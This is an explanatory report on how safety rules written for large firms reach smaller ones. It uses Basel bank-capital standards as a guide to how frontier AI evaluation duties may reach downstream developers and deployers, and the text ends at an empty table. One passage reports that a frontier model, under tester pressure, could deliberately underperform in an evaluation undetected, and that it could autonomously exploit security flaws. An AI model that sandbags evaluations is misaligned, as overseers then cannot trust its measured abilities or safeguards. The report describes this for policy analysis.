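# How AI evaluation rules written for frontier developers reach smaller firms, and what bank regulation shows about it

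## What banks and AI firms must test, and how rules reach firms they were not written for

Regulators often write safety rules with an industry's largest firms in mind, because those firms' failures do the most damage. Smaller firms often end up following the same rules or some version of them. This has long happened in banking. In 1988 supervisors from twelve countries agreed on how much of its owners' money an international bank should have at stake. The European Community was already preparing a matching rule for its credit institutions generally, including those that did no business abroad.

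AI regulation is at an earlier stage. Some governments now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to test those models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A large and growing number of other firms build products on the models or use them at work, and it is not yet settled how much of the testing these firms will have to do.

### What bank capital is for

A bank lends mostly other people's money, and it must repay depositors when they ask, whether or not its borrowers repay their loans. *Capital (General)*, from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, describes capital as the money the owners have invested plus the profits the bank has kept. Capital is not a reserve of cash in a vault. When loans go bad, the losses reduce capital first, and depositors are safe as long as some of it remains.

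The Bank of England's *What is capital?* describes capital as a cushion against unexpected losses and cites 2008, when British banks had too little and the government had to bail out several of them. A bank can increase its capital by holding back profits or selling new shares. Both cost the existing owners something, so without a rule they may choose less capital than depositors and taxpayers would like. Regulators therefore set a capital requirement, which is the minimum share of a bank's assets, usually weighted by risk, that owners' money and similar loss-absorbing funds must cover.

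Take a bank with 100 million of loans to companies and 100 million of home mortgages. Under the first international standard, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), company loans count at 100% of their value. Mortgages count at 50%, because they had "a very low record of loss in most countries". The minimum is 8% of the weighted total:

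- Risk-weighted assets: (100 million × 100%) + (100 million × 50%) = 150 million
- Capital needed: 150 million × 8% = 12 million

So the bank needs at least 12 million in capital and can fund the remaining 188 million with deposits and other borrowing. It would need only 8 million if all its loans were mortgages, and 16 million if they were all company loans. The weights were introduced because, as Brookings' *What is bank capital?* explains, a flat percentage would treat a bank holding US government bonds the same as one lending to risky ventures.

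A leverage ratio divides capital by total assets or exposures, without weighting them by risk. For this bank it is 12 over 200, or 6%, however the bank divides its lending between companies and homeowners. This makes the ratio simpler to check and harder for a bank to inflate, but it also means that holding safer assets doesn't raise it.

Eight per cent is also only a minimum. In December 2025, a Bank of England committee put its benchmark for the British banking system at about 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FPC assessment of bank capital requirements* (2025). The 13% counts only the stronger kind of capital, for which the 1988 minimum was 4%.

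The standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets. The committee says Basel I (July 1988) was meant to strengthen international banks and keep lenient national rules from giving some of them a competitive advantage. Basel II (June 2004) tied capital more closely to risk and added supervisory review and public disclosure. Basel III (December 2010, completed in 2017) was a response to the financial crisis of 2007–09. It required more and better capital, a leverage ratio, and enough ready money to survive a period of stress.

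The Basel Committee's standards do not bind banks directly. Under its charter, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force"; members promise to write the standards into their own countries' rules. The capital accords are meant for internationally active banks. *Simple, resilient and proportional*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, explains that countries can tailor the accords to other banks' size, complexity and risk, an approach usually called proportionality.

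### What a bank model is

Since a 1996 amendment, the Basel standards have allowed banks to use their own models to calculate part of their capital requirement. A mistake in such a model can leave a bank short of capital without anyone noticing. Banks also use models to decide whom to lend to and to manage financial risks.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This would include a formula that uses past borrowers' records to predict how likely a new applicant is to default, but not simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

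A bank's model needs checking partly because it rests on assumptions that may be wrong, and the bank will lend money based on its output. Even an accurate model can do damage if it is used for the wrong purpose. If a bank builds a good model of mortgage defaults and then uses it on loans to restaurants, the estimates may be worthless even though the formula hasn't changed. Model validation is a check by competent people, independent enough to object, that a model is sound, performs as expected and stays within its limits. US regulators have been issuing guidance on it since 2000.

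### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. This comparison matters when a model might help a novice do something dangerous that a search engine would not help with.

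OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, shows roughly what the largest developers now look for. OpenAI found that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That put the model at the "Critical" level of the company's own safety framework. OpenAI tightened its protections in response, including by requiring an alignment evaluation before staff could use such models internally.

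Other tests measured how well the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page). OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to see how often the model misbehaved. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers the risks of biological weapons and automated AI research alongside cyber risk.

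OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. A bank's formula for predicting defaults may be badly wrong, but it does not perform worse because someone is examining it. Evaluators of frontier models have to allow for deliberate underperformance, which takes skills and access that few small firms are likely to have.

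### A laboratory, a software firm and a clinic

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model that can write code, summarise documents and answer questions on almost anything. A medical software firm licenses it, trains it further on clinical letters, connects it to a drug database, and sells the result as a tool that drafts patient notes and suggests doses. A clinic buys the tool, and its doctors use it every day.

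The laboratory is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines the category differently. The software firm is a downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses that term for anyone who modifies another party's model, by further training or by building software around it, but not for those who use a model unchanged. The clinic is a deployer, meaning that it uses an AI system in its own work without necessarily changing the model.

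These labels depend on what a firm does, not its size, and a firm can have more than one. If the clinic started training the model on its own records, it would also become a downstream developer.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" can be a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examines a real case in which a private vendor was the provider of a recruitment tool and a municipality was the deployer. By the same logic, our software firm would be the provider of its dosing tool, even though someone else trained the underlying model.

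Each of the three can find out something the other two cannot easily see. The laboratory can test whether its model refuses to explain how to acquire a chemical weapon. But further training can undo that refusal, and Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer may raise the risk unintentionally. The developer may also know too little about the underlying model to notice, while the laboratory cannot foresee every modification its customers will make. The software firm is well placed to check whether the suggested doses are right. Only the clinic can see whether tired doctors stop reading the notes before signing them. Evaluation has mostly neglected this last sort of problem, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), because the usual methods focus on what models can do.

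A good result for the laboratory's model therefore isn't enough to show that the clinic's tool works well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on outside bodies that would check AI systems, says a finding should apply only to the version, uses and setting that the checkers examined. The same model might screen job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and perhaps only the first use needs an outside check. The Federal Reserve likewise notes that similar models at two banks may carry different risks.

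### Five routes from large firms to small ones

Most directly, a legislature can pass a law that applies a standard designed for large firms to all firms, as the European Community did with bank capital. A small firm can also become subject to a law by doing something the law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, a modified model may count as a new one, so a firm that only adapted a model could take on duties meant for firms that train models. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects this to affect very few firms.

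Supervisors' expectations are less binding and less clearly defined. The Federal Reserve expects its 2026 guidance on models to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but adds that it may be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), from the FDIC, another US bank regulator, applies on its face to every institution the agency supervises. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they may still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices. A cautious manager at a small bank could reasonably decide that it is safer to follow the guidance.

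Contracts can extend a rule to firms it does not address, even when no official is involved. US regulators consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, data and performance of a model it buys. The bank therefore asks the vendor for evidence, and the vendor has to provide it or risk losing the sale, even though the guidance does not address software companies. In the AI example, the laboratory's licence might forbid certain modifications or require tests after them, and the clinic might refuse to buy without seeing test results.

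Rules also spread through reputation and the market access that comes with it. In 1988 the Basel Committee sent its standard to supervisors around the world to encourage adoption outside the Group of Ten. The Committee had no power over them, but virtually every country with active international banks eventually adopted the standard. A software firm might likewise publish evaluations that no law requires because hospitals have come to expect them from any serious supplier.

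The fifth route is through lenders, insurers and assessors. A lender can make a loan conditional on meeting a standard, and an insurer can do the same with cover. Assessors have less to withhold, but an unfavourable report can be enough to make a firm comply. Between 2012 and 2016 the Basel Committee reviewed how all its members had implemented the risk-based capital rules, and many of them brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews. However, the reviews put pressure on governments, not small firms. In AI, outside verification bodies could come to play a similar part. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents saw these bodies as useful mainly for high-risk uses.

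The route a rule takes to a firm matters because it affects whether anyone adjusts the rule for smaller or simpler firms. A legislature can exempt firms below a threshold for assets, revenue, staff or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A supervisor can ask less of a simple bank. But a hospital's purchasing office has no particular reason to consider whether a ten-person supplier can afford the tests on its standard form. A contract might therefore impose the full rule on a firm that the law deliberately exempted.

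For both banks and AI firms, the question is when a rule written for large firms reaches small ones, in what form, at what cost and with what effect. A small firm might face the full rule, a simplified version, advice or a contract clause. Cost is a concern because much compliance work does not shrink with the size of the firm. The rule might reduce the risk, or it might encourage regulatory arbitrage, where firms lawfully restructure, relocate or relabel an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the risk stays much the same.

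Bank regulation will not settle all of these questions for AI. A bank with a tenth of the loans can lose roughly a tenth as much, so size is a rough guide to how much harm its failure would do. But a ten-person software firm may be working with one of the most capable models in the world, and if its changes remove the model's safeguards, the firm's small size does not limit the damage.

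## Basel capital rules in countries that did not write them

By the late 1990s more than a hundred countries outside the Basel Committee had based their bank regulation on its 1988 standard, as Jones and Zeitz (2019) report in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*. They did so although no treaty required it and no inspector could penalise a country that declined.

Basel I spread partly because it was easy to copy. The document was about 30 pages long, and supervisors who adopted it had to check little more than the kind of sum shown earlier for a bank with company loans and mortgages. A government with few specialists could adopt it for much less than it would have spent designing its own rules. In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, Jones and Zeitz (2017) mention that regulators also have a self-interested reason to follow international practice, because doing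 so makes them harder to blame if a crisis comes.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which lend to governments and advise them, encouraged all countries to adopt Basel I along with the Basel Core Principles, a more general set of standards for supervising banks. Wilf, whom Jones and Zeitz cite, found that a country's dealings with the IMF help explain whether it adopted Basel I. But the IMF's influence had limits, since borrowers have often delayed or avoided doing what it asked.

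The nearest thing to enforcement was the risk of losing access to foreign markets. The US Federal Reserve can license a foreign bank only if the bank has enough capital and its home authorities supervise it thoroughly. In the 2000s American and European regulators commonly used the Core Principles, and later Basel II, to judge whether a home country's supervision was good enough. Taiwan and South Korea had adopted Basel I because their authorities feared that foreign markets would close to banks that did not comply.

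### Basel II and III spread without a campaign

Basel II was more than 300 pages long and Basel III more than 600. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, cites an estimate by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that a large bank could easily need over 200 million calculations to work out its capital requirement under Basel II. Haldane said a competent clerk could have done it on the back of an envelope under Basel I.

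The IMF and the World Bank did not promote these standards as they had Basel I. In 2011 they joined the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in advising countries with weak supervision or few international links to get the Core Principles right first. Their advice to individual countries varied. Belize's entry in the Financial Stability Institute's *Basel II, 2.5 and III Implementation* (2015) says the country was adopting neither standard because the IMF had told it that traditional banking did not require them. In francophone West Africa, the IMF strongly encouraged adoption.

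Many governments adopted the Basel rules regardless of the advice. The BIS's Financial Stability Institute published survey answers from 98 jurisdictions that belonged to neither the Committee nor the EU. Jones and Zeitz used its surveys to build a dataset of 100 jurisdictions. By 2015, 71 of these had at least one part of Basel II in place and 19 more had drafted rules, so 90 were adopting it in some sense. For Basel III, 41 had adopted at least one part and 40 more had started work, for a total of 81.

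These totals probably make the standards look more widespread than they were. Spot checks of national rules mostly confirmed the answers, but the survey was voluntary, and regulators with progress to report had more reason to reply. The Institute also carried over 25 answers from the year before. A country with a single draft rule counts towards the 90 just as much as a country with all of Basel II.

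Hohl, Sison and colleagues surveyed non-members again in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (2018). They classed 60 as using Basel III's main capital rules, 10 as using Basel II and 30 as still using Basel I. These figures don't show a sudden jump in adoption since 2015, because the later survey included 20 EU countries that the earlier one had left out, and those countries have to follow EU law.

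Richer countries were more likely to have adopted Basel III. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) draws on the Bank's most recent survey, which covered 134 countries in 2016. In that survey, 84% of high-income countries had adopted Basel III, against about a third of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income ones. Almost two-thirds of the low-income countries still used Basel I. The figure of zero for low-income countries is now out of date. By January 2019, Rwanda and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, seven of whose eight members were low-income countries, had each adopted ten of the eighteen components of Basel II and III that Jones counts.

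The Basel Committee's own members have not finished implementing Basel III either. The Committee reported in October 2025 that around 80% of members had the final credit-risk and operational-risk rules in effect (*Basel Committee reports further progress on Basel III implementation*, 2025). In March 2026, the members' central-bank governors and heads of supervision said that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

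### Which parts countries take

Jones and Zeitz divide Basel II into ten components. Eight are methods of calculating required capital for credit risk (borrowers do not repay), market risk (market prices move against the bank) and operational risk (fraud, faulty systems or outside events cause losses). Each kind of risk has simpler methods, which rely on figures from the supervisor or credit rating agencies, and advanced ones, which rely on the bank's own models. The other two components are supervisory review and public disclosure.

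The average non-member had adopted 3.5 of the ten by 2015. Twenty-nine jurisdictions had adopted none, and only 15 had adopted eight or more. Among the 66 that had adopted at least one of the capital methods, 59 had rules for credit risk, 57 for operational risk and only 38 for market risk, which matters less where banks do little trading.

Only 19 jurisdictions let banks use their own models for any risk, and that number had not grown since 2010. Most adopters of Basel II outside the Committee therefore left out its main novelty, the wider use of such models. In 2010, for example, Egypt's central bank published draft rules that included the advanced methods, but it then brought only the simple ones into force, to give banks time to digest them. Costa Rica left out the rules on securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities, because its banks rarely did it.

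Non-members had adopted even less of Basel III, with an average of 1.3 components out of eight:

| Component of Basel III | Adopters in 2015, of 100 jurisdictions |
|---|---:|
| Stricter definition of what counts as capital | 34 |
| Extra capital of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, below which a bank must limit payouts | 24 |
| Enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress | 21 |
| Extra capital when lending across the economy grows too fast | 16 |
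| Extra requirements for banks that matter to the national economy | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | 13 |
| Capital against default by partners in derivatives and similar trades | 10 |
| Extra capital for banks that matter to the world economy | 1 |

Uptake of the rule in the last row is low because almost none of these countries is home to a bank it covers, not because they were reluctant to adopt it. The low uptake of the leverage ratio is more surprising. It is among the simplest rules in the package, yet by 2018 only 16 of the 100 jurisdictions that Hohl and colleagues surveyed had adopted it. Countries seem to have avoided the advanced models because they are complex, but that can't explain why so few adopted the leverage ratio.

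### Why some countries take more than others

Jones and Zeitz (2019) tested whether regulators copy countries that their own country is connected to. They counted how many of the ten Basel II components each country outside the Basel Committee had adopted, covering 96 countries in 2008 and 65 in 2013. The 2013 group is smaller because several large economies joined the Committee in 2009 and because Jones and Zeitz left EU countries out of the 2013 count.

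Their method uses what statisticians call a spatial lag, although distance plays no part in it here. For each country, Jones and Zeitz listed the other countries to which it had a particular kind of tie, and averaged the number of components those countries had adopted. In symbols, the lag for country *i* is

S*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* w*ᵢⱼ* y*ⱼ*

where y*ⱼ* is the number of components that country *j* has adopted. The weights w*ᵢⱼ* are equal for all the countries tied to country *i*, zero for the rest, and add up to 1. A country with five partners that have each adopted two components scores 2. A country with a single partner that has adopted all ten scores 10. The measure therefore captures how far a country's partners have gone and ignores how many partners it has.

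Jones and Zeitz then ran a regression to see whether this average, taken from the year before, predicted the country's own count. They did this for four kinds of tie:

- **Foreign banks coming in.** Morocco has a tie to France because French banks operate there.
- **Domestic banks going out.** Nigeria had ties to Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda, Cameroon and the United Kingdom in 2008, because Nigerian banks had subsidiaries in all five.
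- **Supervisors' networks.** Thailand had ties to 18 countries whose supervisors met Thai officials in regional and other forums.
- **Competition for capital.** Namibia had ties to Brazil, India and other countries with the same credit rating, on the assumption that investors compare countries of similar risk.

They controlled for trade because, if countries imitated their main trading partners, the apparent effect of banking ties might be an effect of economic openness in general. The regression also controlled for region, the size of the financial sector, corruption, recent IMF agreements and several other factors.

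In 2008, the ties through banks abroad and supervisors' networks mattered, while trade made no significant difference. A country had adopted 0.57 more components for each additional component adopted, on average, by the countries that hosted its banks, and 1.09 more for each additional component adopted, on average, by the countries that shared a supervisors' network with it. These averages varied by different amounts across countries, so it is fairer to compare a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each. That difference corresponded to roughly 0.7 components for banks abroad and 0.9 for networks, compared with 0.6 for the size of the financial sector and almost 1 for how far a few large banks dominated the market.

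Jones and Zeitz illustrate their argument with Colombia and Madagascar, which each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. Colombia, whose foreign banks came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, had adopted six components. Madagascar, whose foreign banks came from France, Mauritius and Mali, had adopted one. However, incoming foreign banks were one of the weaker ties, with no significant effect once the regression included the others.

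In 2013, by contrast, neither banks abroad nor supervisors' networks had a significant effect in the full model, but competition for capital now did. Three more components among a country's competitors were associated with about 0.8 more at home. Jones and Zeitz attribute this to the change in the sample, which no longer included countries such as China and Brazil whose banks were expanding abroad. That is plausible, but it also means the 2008 results may not describe the smaller economies that remained.

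The effect of networks reappeared in a set of alternative models for both years, but the effect of banks abroad did not. Even the network result should be read with caution, because supervisors who join the same forum may have similar banks and problems, and might have made similar choices without meeting.

### Eleven country studies

Interviews can show who inside a government wanted the rules, which regressions cannot. Jones presents the findings of a four-year project whose researchers interviewed more than 200 regulators, bank employees and experts in eleven places, counting the West African union as one. In 2015 only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had implemented any of Basel II or III. By January 2019 all but Ethiopia had. Reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the rules.

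In Ghana, politicians led the adoption of Basel standards. The New Patriotic Party (NPP) had close links to international finance and wanted to make the country a financial centre for West Africa. Its rival, the National Democratic Congress (NDC), was more interested in directing credit to productive industries and supporting Ghanaian-owned banks. Work on the standards advanced when the NPP was in office. In 2015, under the NDC, Ghana was one of ten jurisdictions that reported having taken no steps towards Basel II. The NPP then returned to power, began a radical reform in 2017, and had eight components of Basel II and III in place by the start of 2019. Ghana's banks are very unlikely to have changed enough in those four years to explain the shift.

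Elsewhere officials took the initiative. Kenya's central bank, which was independent and well connected to its counterparts abroad, adopted seven components with little opposition from the country's fairly well-capitalised banks. In the West African union, the regional central bank acted under IMF influence, while national governments and local banks took little part, which made the rules harder to enforce. Ethiopia, which had the fewest international banking links of the eleven, adopted none of the components because its government wanted to keep control over who received credit.

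The project's researchers found little lobbying by foreign banks for Basel rules that local competitors would struggle to meet, though they had expected it. Foreign banks mostly adapted to local conditions and viewed regulation much as domestic banks did, which fits the weak result for incoming banks in the regressions.

In three of the eleven countries, Jones finds mock compliance, in which authorities adopt rules on paper but do not apply them. Angola is a clear case. Its banks often lent without collateral, political insiders obtained banking licences, and the regime used credit to secure support, so powerful people had reason to resist stronger supervision. But a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and falling oil prices from 2014 made it urgent for Angolan banks to keep their links to foreign banks. The government needed to show that it was regulating its banks to an international standard,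 so it adopted five components of Basel II and III. It did not enforce them, and lending remained as political as before.

Mock compliance can begin with sincere support for the rules. Nigeria's regulators believed in Basel II, but they held back from enforcing it because strict enforcement might have obliged them to intervene in fragile banks that provided jobs and credit. Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh's *Vietnam* describes reformers in the ruling party who wanted international rules to discipline state-owned banks. Vietnam's central bank formally adopted Basel II, but a domestic banking crisis then nearly stopped its implementation. In both countries, the weakness of banks was a reason for not applying the rules, even though stricter supervision might have helped weak banks most.

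Counts of adopted rules can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Jones and Zeitz list Bolivia among the countries that reported adopting all ten components of Basel II by 2015. In its survey response, Bolivia described eight of the ten as published but not yet in force. Jones's count for 2019, which also covers Basel III, is five components.

### Whether the rules suit poorer countries

The capital levels that Basel II and III require are rarely the main problem for poorer countries. In a 2011 World Bank survey of non-members, only 15% of regulators said Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. Many developing countries already set higher minimums. Fiji had not adopted Basel II's capital rules but required its banks to hold 12%, compared with the Basel minimum of 8%.

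Complexity is a more serious objection. Even under the simple method for credit risk, a supervisor has to decide which rating agencies to accept, monitor them, and check that banks use their ratings properly. Some countries have hardly any ratings to use. If banks may use their own models, the supervisor also needs staff who can tell when a model is bad and have the standing to withdraw permission for it. Jones and Zeitz point out that even long-standing members of the Committee have found this difficult. In a small agency, the people doing this work would probably otherwise be inspecting banks.

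The effect on lending is harder to establish. *Global Banking Rules Need Review*, a newspaper opinion article, argues that bank regulation is impeding developing economies' efforts to raise private capital when they need trillions of dollars of investment. This is plausible, because a loan with a high risk weight ties up more of the owners' money, so a bank may prefer to lend elsewhere. The central bank of the Philippines took the danger seriously enough to change the weights on loans to small and medium-sized firms. But where banks already hold far more capital than the rules require, a somewhat higher weight may not affect their lending at all. The case that Basel has deprived poor countries of credit therefore looks weaker than the case that it has overstretched their supervisors.

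Defenders of the spread of the standards can reply that hardly any country adopts them whole. Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of their 100 jurisdictions had modified the capital rules in some way. Egypt's caution about models and Costa Rica's omission of securitisation both look sensible. The regressions also lend some support, since countries with larger financial sectors adopt more of the standards, as one would expect if regulators took what suited their banks. And Jones argues that a country seems to gain much the same reputation from adopting part of the package as all of it, which would mean it loses little by leaving out whatever doesn't fit.

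This reply is persuasive about much of what countries leave out, and less so about what they take. 

When the World Bank and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision surveyed 90 jurisdictions in 2020, some gave reasons that had little to do with risk for adopting full or stricter rules. They wanted to keep their correspondent banks (the foreign banks that handle their international payments), satisfy rating agencies and foreign supervisors, or keep up with their neighbours (*Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision*, 2021).

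Some countries' selections of Basel rules also leave out a safeguard against errors in banks' models. Of the 40 countries in the 2018 survey that used Basel III and let banks rely on their own models, six had adopted the leverage ratio and 24 others had set a floor on the capital requirement a model could produce. The remaining ten had neither, so a bank whose model underestimated its risks could end up with too little capital.

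Tailoring also takes skilled work. Regulators in the 2020 survey commonly said that it had eased the burden on them, but some said that strain on their staff was one of the main difficulties. About 45% of those who tailored the rules thought it had helped stability, and none thought it had done harm. But fewer than a quarter had assessed whether their approach worked, so these views are mostly impressions. Jones proposes that the Committee build simpler versions into the standards from the start, because adapting them now falls to the supervisors with the fewest people to do it.

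## Simplified capital rules for small banks

A government that adopts a Basel standard has to decide which of its banks must follow it. Under Basel II, American regulators required only the largest banks to use the advanced approaches, which rely on banks' own risk models. The EU, by contrast, applied the accord to all its banks, as it had done with Basel I.

The gap remained under Basel III. *Proportionality in banking regulation* (Castro Carvalho, Hohl and colleagues, 2017) put the American threshold for the full standards at $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposures. Smaller American banks followed domestic rules, which were often close to Basel's and not necessarily weaker. Restoy (2019), then chairman of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, said in his speech *Proportionality in financial regulation* that Basel III applied to nearly all EU banks, with a few exceptions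 for smaller ones.

The EU wanted banks across its single market to compete under the same rules. A shared set of rules was manageable while the rules were short. The EU's two main banking laws now run to about 1,000 pages, and technical standards and guidelines add thousands more, according to KZBS's *Simplification of regulations for small banks in Europe and the United States* (2026). KZBS represents Polish cooperative banks and wants lighter rules for them.

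Brazil, like the EU, first applied Basel II's minimum capital standards to its whole financial system, more than 1,400 institutions including credit unions and securities dealers, in the hope of making the system more stable. But the standards required supervisors to exercise a good deal of judgement over every one of these firms. In 2017 Brazil divided the institutions into five segments and planned to apply all of Basel III only to the top one.

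### Who counts as small

The Basel Committee has deliberately never defined a small bank. It refers authorities to a bank's size, complexity and risk profile, and lets them choose how to measure each. In September 2026 the BIS's Financial Stability Institute published a comparison of small-bank regimes in Brazil, China, the EU, Switzerland, the UK and the US. Asset size was the only criterion that all six used, and the thresholds varied widely.

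Assets are easy to measure, but a fixed asset threshold catches more banks as prices rise and the economy grows. Brazil avoids this by comparing an institution's exposures with the country's GDP. In its 2017 scheme, the top segment was for banks with exposures of at least 10% of GDP or large assets abroad. Six banks qualified, and they held about 70% of the system's exposures. Institutions below 0.1% of GDP went into the bottom two segments. The lowest, for firms that did not operate as banks, had 989 members and about 1% of the system's assets.

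Authorities need measures of complexity besides size, because a small bank may trade derivatives or lend mostly abroad. They can cap the size of a bank's trading book or set a minimum share of domestic business. To account for risk profile, they can use the supervisor's own assessment of the bank or limit the simplified rules to banks with a minimum level of capital or liquidity.

The BIS suggests pairing each exemption with an entry condition. For example, a regime might drop the capital requirement for market risk but admit only banks with small trading books. The exemption then sacrifices little protection, because the banks that receive it face little market risk.

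Some countries, such as Brazil and Switzerland, assign each bank to a class that determines most of its rules. Others decide rule by rule whether a bank qualifies for a simpler version, so a bank with few derivatives gets a simpler rule on derivatives while its other rules stay the same. Castro Carvalho and colleagues found that the EU uses this second method. They consider classes simpler to run but think rule-by-rule relief fits each bank more closely.

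### A high leverage ratio instead of risk weights

The US and Switzerland let small banks stop calculating risk-weighted assets if they keep a high leverage ratio. The American version, the community bank leverage ratio, has been in use since 2020 and is open to banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The original proposal, as Restoy described it, also required limited trading and limited off-balance-sheet exposures, such as loans a bank has promised but not yet paid out.

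The ratio originally had to be above 9%. US regulators lowered this to 8% from 1 July 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* (2026). They wanted more banks to qualify for the simpler measure, and argued that 8% is still well above the leverage ratio community banks would otherwise have to meet. New banks can use it too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Lower Community Bank Leverage Ratio Requirements* (2026).

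Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, sorts banks and securities firms into five categories. Those in the lowest two can apply to join its Small Banks Regime. The category above them starts at 17 billion francs of assets, with further thresholds for assets under management, protected deposits and required capital. KZBS lists three conditions that a member must meet at all times:

- a simplified leverage ratio of at least 8%;
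- an average liquidity coverage ratio of at least 110% over twelve months, so that easily sold assets exceed the cash that might flow out in 30 days of stress;
- a refinancing ratio of at least 100%, which checks that stable funding covers the bank's loans.

FINMA can still refuse a bank that takes too much interest-rate risk or faces proceedings over money laundering or misconduct. Members no longer calculate risk-weighted assets or hold the usual buffers (capital above the minimum), and they have lighter duties on disclosure, outsourcing and internal audit. In 2024 the regime had 55 members, about a quarter of the 221 firms in the two lowest categories. The rest may have lacked the capital or liquidity to join, or may have thought the relief was not worth the conditions.

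### A simpler risk-weighted ratio

The UK is keeping the risk-weighted ratio for small banks but removing parts of it. The changes come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Most take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the PRA's *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026). Banks choose whether to join, and to be eligible a bank must meet a long list of criteria, which KZBS summarises:

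- average assets of no more than £20 billion over three years;
- at least 85% of its credit exposures in the UK on average over three years, and never less than 75%;
- a trading book of no more than £44 million and no more than 5% of assets, little foreign-exchange risk and no positions in commodities;
- no use of its own models to calculate capital for credit risk;
- no payment system of its own, and no clearing, settlement, custody or correspondent banking for banks outside its group;
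- no foreign parent.

Even a tiny bank is ineligible for the simplified rules if it runs a payment system, because the bank's failure could interrupt payments for everyone who uses the system.

The minimum capital ratio stays the same for small banks, according to *Strong and Simple* (Bayliss, 2025), a presentation by a PRA official. They will use Basel's latest standard risk weights, but they will not need capital for foreign-exchange or commodity risk or, with minor exceptions, for the risk that the other party to a derivative defaults. The entry criteria keep most of these risks small.

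The PRA is also replacing three capital buffers, two of which vary over time, with a single buffer that it sets for each bank at no less than 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. That minimum is lower than the 4.5% that the consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Small Domestic Deposit Takers (SDDT) Regime* gives for the old buffers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the PRA can set a bank's new buffer above the minimum, and the new buffer doesn't follow the economic cycle as one of the old ones did. The PRA says it refused changes that would have made small banks less resilient.

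Small banks can now update their internal assessments of their capital needs every two years instead of every year, unless they are new or growing. The PRA is also dropping 51 reporting templates for small banks. By October 2025, 56 of about 80 eligible firms had joined the simplified regime, according to the PRA's *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2025). The PRA took this as a sign of support, but one respondent to its consultation thought the only saving would come from simpler internal assessments.

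In a more explicit trade-off, China exempts small banks from capital buffers and the market risk requirement but sets a higher minimum than Basel's for Common Equity Tier 1, the strongest kind of capital. Brazil has simplified the risk-weighted ratio for small banks only in limited ways.

### The same ratio with less reporting

The EU gives small banks the least relief on capital. It applies broadly similar capital, leverage and liquidity requirements to banks of all sizes, but small and non-complex institutions, with assets of up to €5 billion, file shorter reports with supervisors and disclose less to the public. Brazil has also cut what small banks must disclose to the public, but has left their reports to supervisors largely unchanged.

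The EU may go further, though neither of two proposals made in 2025 is law. Germany's bank supervisor, BaFin, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, suggested letting small banks apply to replace risk-weighted requirements with a leverage ratio. They drew on the Swiss and American regimes, according to the industry website banking.vision. At the end of the year the European Central Bank recommended raising the €5 billion threshold and simplifying stress tests, recovery plans and reporting for the banks below it.

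### One bank under three regimes

A hypothetical bank has 2 billion in assets, counted in dollars, pounds or euros depending on the regime. It holds 1.2 billion of home mortgages, 600 million of loans to companies and 200 million of government bonds. It does no trading, lends only at home and has no foreign parent, so it is small and simple enough for the American, British and EU regimes.

To keep the sum short, mortgages count at 50% and company loans at 100%, as in the earlier example, and government bonds count at zero. (Current risk weights are more detailed.)

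- Risk-weighted assets: (1.2 billion × 50%) + (600 million × 100%) + (200 million × 0%) = 1.2 billion

In the last column of the table, the bank replaces all its mortgages with company loans, which raises its risk-weighted assets to 1.8 billion.

| Regime | Requirement | Capital needed | After the switch to company loans |
|---|---|---:|---:|
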